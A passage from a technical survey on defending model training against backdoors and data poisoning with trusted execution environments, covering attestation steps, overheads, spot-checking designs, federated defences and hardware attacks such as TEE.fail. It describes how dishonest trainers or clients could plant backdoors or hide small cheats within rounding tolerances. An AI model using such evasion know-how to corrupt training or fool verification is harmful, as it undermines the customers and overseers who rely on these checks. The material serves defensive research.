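Neither method helps a customer who hires a trainer unless the trainer uses it. A dishonest trainer can run ordinary training instead, or use the method and add a backdoor afterwards. Huang and colleagues limit their defence to training on untrusted samples. In federated training, both methods face the same obstacle as data screening, since only the clients hold the examples.

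### How the hardware proves what it is running

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, protects a program from the computer's owner. For training on graphics processors (GPUs), it has two parts. The central processor (CPU) runs a confidential virtual machine, a complete operating system whose memory the CPU encrypts with a key that the owner never receives. The GPU runs in a confidential mode that prevents the owner from accessing its memory. The CPU and GPU encrypt all data they exchange, because the owner could tap the connection.

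The customer also needs evidence that this protection is switched on and that the right program is running, and attestation supplies it. Patidar, Bindra and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel® TDX and Encrypted CVMs*, describe a commercial platform that rents machines from anonymous owners. Its designers work at Manifold Labs, which runs the platform, and at Intel. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed the GPU's part of the process from experiments, patents and published driver code. Together, the two papers give the following sequence:

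1. The platform encrypts a disk image for the virtual machine and calculates the hashes that a correct start-up should produce.
2. As the virtual machine starts, the CPU hashes the firmware and the core of the operating system. It signs a report of these hashes. A key service unlocks the disk only if they match the expected ones.
3. The GPU loads only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. It agrees on encryption keys with the driver inside the virtual machine and closes most of the owner's direct access.
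4. The GPU produces a report of its own firmware and settings. It signs the report with a key derived from a secret that NVIDIA puts into each chip at the factory.
5. A checking program traces the signature back to NVIDIA's root certificate, asks NVIDIA whether it has revoked any certificate in the chain, and compares the hashes with NVIDIA's approved values.
6. The virtual machine places the GPU's report inside a new CPU report, along with a random number from the checker, and the CPU signs the whole. The machine receives work only if this combined report passes.

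The random number prevents the owner from replaying an old report. Putting one report inside the other ties the GPU to that virtual machine. The platform repeats the combined check about every 72 minutes.

Attestation identifies a program but does not show that it is free of backdoors, so the customer must already know the hash of a program that is. In a training job, the program would also have to hash the dataset and starting weights and include those hashes in its report, or the trainer could swap in different data or weights. If the program draws its random numbers inside the enclave, the trainer cannot use them to hide a backdoor.

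A check at start-up can also miss what happens later. In *ENCLAVEX*, Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) point out that many cloud companies manage virtual machines with Kubernetes, whose administrators can open a command line inside a running confidential machine. An administrator could then act as the machine's most privileged user, even though every hash was correct when it started. EnclaveX adds a check on the application itself and gives the decryption keys only to that application. It also disables the functions that would let an administrator copy the application's memory.

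### What protected training costs

Most of the overhead comes from communication. When several GPUs train one model, they have to exchange gradients or intermediate results at every step, and protected GPUs must encrypt each message and check that nobody has altered it.

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, measured this cost for GPUs that each hold a full copy of the model. If n GPUs combine their gradients in k separate exchanges, the number of encryption and checking operations per step is

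4 × k × (n − 1)

GPT-2-XL, a language model with about 1.5 billion parameters, needs 142 exchanges per step, which makes 1,704 operations with four GPUs. Combining exchanges into larger messages reduces their number. In a two-GPU test, the best setting cut them from 145 to 9.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports training times on a newer machine with eight B200 GPUs. The table compares each protected job with the same job run without protection.

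| Study | Training job | Time with protection, compared with none |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, four GPUs | Average of six models, usual settings | 8.68 times |
| Lee and colleagues, four GPUs | GPT-2-XL, usual settings | 41.6 times |
| Lee and colleagues, four GPUs | GPT-2-XL, larger messages | 3.03 times |
| Asad and Grunseid, eight GPUs | Model with 41 billion parameters, 16-bit numbers | 1.13 times |
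| Asad and Grunseid, eight GPUs | The same model, 8-bit numbers | 1.24 times |
| Asad and Grunseid, eight GPUs | Model with about 43 billion parameters that uses only some of its parts for each token | 1.11 times |

The two studies disagree sharply, largely because they handled the encryption differently. NVIDIA had not yet released the drivers for protected training on several GPUs when Lee and colleagues did their study, so they imitated the encryption in software. They checked this imitation against a real protected GPU, but only for single-GPU training. Asad and Grunseid used real hardware that encrypts the links between GPUs, and the encryption reduced the links' bandwidth by only 10% to 18%. Their figures are the better guide to current machines.

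Asad and Grunseid, who work for a company called Confidential.ai, measured the overhead only for training on one machine. In training across several machines, protected GPUs have to send data to the network card through the CPU, and Lee and colleagues expect encryption on the CPU to become the main bottleneck. Large training runs use many machines, so their overhead could be well above 13%. Asad and Grunseid also did not test security.

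The performance loss from protection when running a finished model is a poor guide to the loss when training one. On the B200 machine, protection reduced a language model's throughput by about 1% to 3% in a well-configured system and by 30% to 40% with standard software. On an H200, an older GPU, Schambach and colleagues measured a loss of 35% to 63%, which was smallest when the GPU handled many requests at once.

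### A small trusted core that checks an ordinary GPU

Many GPUs, including the A100 and the RTX 4090, have no confidential mode. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, September 2026) uses an enclave on the CPU to check an ordinary GPU. It aims to certify differential privacy, a method that limits how much any one person's record can affect the finished model. The training program limits each example's gradient to a maximum length C and adds random noise to the total. The noise makes the model less accurate, so a company may be tempted to leave it out.

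The GPU does most of the computing, and the enclave retains control of the model:

1. The enclave stores the official copy of the model and draws the random numbers.
2. The GPU computes the gradients, shortens them and returns their average.
3. The enclave rejects any average longer than C, apart from a tiny allowance for rounding. No honest average of shortened gradients can be longer.
4. At randomly chosen steps, which the GPU cannot predict, the enclave repeats the GPU's calculation and compares the results.
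5. The enclave adds the noise and updates the model.

This took 4.4% to 14.9% longer than ordinary private training on a GPU for language model fine-tuning. Training entirely inside the CPU enclave took 8.0 to 9.2 times as long.

As with other spot checks, rare cheating is hard to catch. If the enclave checks each step with 5% probability, it would detect cheating about 92% of the time when a company submits 50 false steps, but only 5% of the time when it submits one. Ge and colleagues accept the risk of missing fewer than 50 false steps because so few brought the company little benefit in their tests. Even when the company chose the best moments to cheat, 50 false steps improved the results by less than one point on every task but one, where the gain was 2.3 points.

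As in proof-of-learning, rounding makes honest results differ slightly, so a cheat can hide small shifts within the permitted difference. Ge and colleagues keep a running total of the differences found at checked steps and stop training when it exceeds a budget. If the budget is 0.2C and a cheat shifts every step by 0.02C in the same direction, the total exceeds the budget at the 11th check. If the enclave checks 5% of steps, that happens after about 220 steps, when the shifts add up to 4.4C. Without the running total, the shifts could reach 300C over 15,000 steps. If a difference is unusually large, the enclave repeats the calculation at higher precision before deciding whether to accept the result.

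The design is less suited to preventing poisoning. Ge and colleagues studied cheats who wanted a more accurate model, and they do not claim that every kind of rare cheating is harmless. Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed only one round to plant a backdoor, although the length limit in step 3 would have blocked their greatly enlarged update. A company that also supplies the data can poison the examples and let the GPU compute their gradients correctly, without cheating at any step. The examples are also unencrypted on the GPU, so the design does not protect a customer's secret data from the machine's owner.

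### Enclaves in federated training

An enclave on the server can resolve the conflict between secure aggregation and defences that inspect individual updates. Each client encrypts its update for the enclave, which decrypts all of them, applies a rule such as Krum or FLTrust and releases only the combined result. The server's operator never sees any individual update, and attestation lets the clients confirm which rule the enclave applies. The rule still depends on its usual assumptions, such as an honest majority or a clean root dataset.

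CrowdGuard, which Phillip Rieger and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in 2024, also puts enclaves on the clients. Its clients test one another's models before the server combines them, whereas BaFFLe's clients test only the combined model. Each client's enclave runs the other clients' models on that client's data and compares the activity in their inner layers. This can reveal a backdoored model even if its answers look normal. The client then votes on which models are poisoned, and the server groups the votes to filter out dishonest ones.

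The enclaves are mainly for privacy, because a client that could read another client's model might learn about the data it was trained on. Rieger and colleagues report that CrowdGuard flagged every poisoned model and no honest ones in a range of experiments, including some with non-IID data. But an enclave cannot verify that the data a client supplies for testing models is genuine, so CrowdGuard still needs most clients to be honest.

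A client's enclave could also run the training and attest that the client followed the agreed program. As with a proof of training, a malicious client could then corrupt only its data, but this requires suitable hardware. Patidar et al. and Ge et al. use enclaves built into server processors, which hospitals and banks can buy but volunteers with home computers usually lack.

### How the protection can fail

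An attacker who breaks into the confidential virtual machine also defeats the GPU's protection, because that machine holds the program and the data and controls the GPU. Gu, Valdez and colleagues cite a series of security flaws that researchers found in AMD's and Intel's virtual-machine protection between 2022 and 2026. Manufacturers have to fix such flaws with updates, so a customer should also check that the attested firmware is recent.

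Physical access is a more serious problem. In October 2025, researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which uses an inexpensive device attached to a server's memory connection. It exposed secrets from enclaves on current Intel and AMD server processors, including keys that sign Intel's attestation reports. A server owner with such a key can produce a valid-looking report for a program that is not running in an enclave. Intel and AMD do not promise protection against physical attacks of this kind.

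Physical attacks matter most where the customer has the least reason to trust the machine's owner. A large cloud company can guard its buildings and has a reputation to lose, while an anonymous provider can tamper with the machine in private. Patidar and colleagues assume that the owner has full physical control but cannot forge attestation signatures. After TEE.fail, a customer can't safely assume both.

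Customers also have to trust the manufacturers. NVIDIA issues the GPU's identity, publishes the approved hashes and decides which certificates to revoke. Patidar and colleagues also rely on Intel's service to verify the CPU's reports. If someone stole either company's root signing keys, customers could no longer trust the checks. Most of NVIDIA's design is secret, so outsiders struggle to test it.

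Gu, Valdez and colleagues examined how the H100 GPU protects itself from the machine's owner. In confidential mode, 99.78% of the control registers they probed returned zero, but 1,042 still returned nonzero values, and NVIDIA has not documented what some of these registers do. They also found that NVIDIA's driver encrypts the contents of its control commands but leaves most of the accompanying information readable. An owner could change some of that information to reorder, repeat or drop commands. They did not establish whether the main path for computing tasks is safe, because its software is closed. They reported their findings to NVIDIA.

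Some of the weaknesses reveal only the timing or size of transfers. Those matter to a customer with secret data, but they do not let the machine's owner poison a model. Control over the order of commands is more worrying for training, although it falls well short of letting the owner plant a chosen backdoor. Enclaves also do not prevent the owner from switching the machine off.

Even perfect hardware does not protect against poisoned training data. The customer can reduce this risk by including a defence in the agreed program. For example, an enclave could run anti-backdoor learning, and the customer could use attestation to check that the trainer had not skipped it. This defence would still miss any poison that the network does not learn unusually fast.

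### The least trust that can suffice

The table lists the weakest assumptions under which an existing defence offers useful protection. Stronger attacks may still defeat that defence.

| Situation | Least trust that can suffice | Is a trusted environment needed? | What remains unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure aggregation hides single updates | Range proofs that limit each update's length, and mostly honest clients to test the global model | Only if a defence must inspect single updates; an attested enclave can do so privately | Backdoors that build up from small updates |
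| Malicious clients, honest server that can read updates | An honest majority in every round or a clean root dataset; fixed identities too if attackers persist | No | Narrow backdoors, and attackers whose updates stay consistent |
| Malicious server | A cryptographic proof of the aggregation, and a way for clients to check that the server used their updates | An attested enclave can replace the proof | Poison that the agreed rule lets through |
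| Hired trainer, trusted data and starting weights | One honest auditor who repeats the whole run with the agreed random numbers | Yes, if there is no such auditor or the data must stay secret | With an enclave, physical attacks and hardware flaws |
| Untrusted data, defender runs the training | The defender's own computer and training program | The defender's own computer is enough | Poison that does not behave as the defence expects |
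| Untrusted data and a hired trainer | An honest auditor or sound attested hardware, with a defence built into the agreed program | Yes, if there is no such auditor | Poison that the defence misses, and attacks on the hardware |
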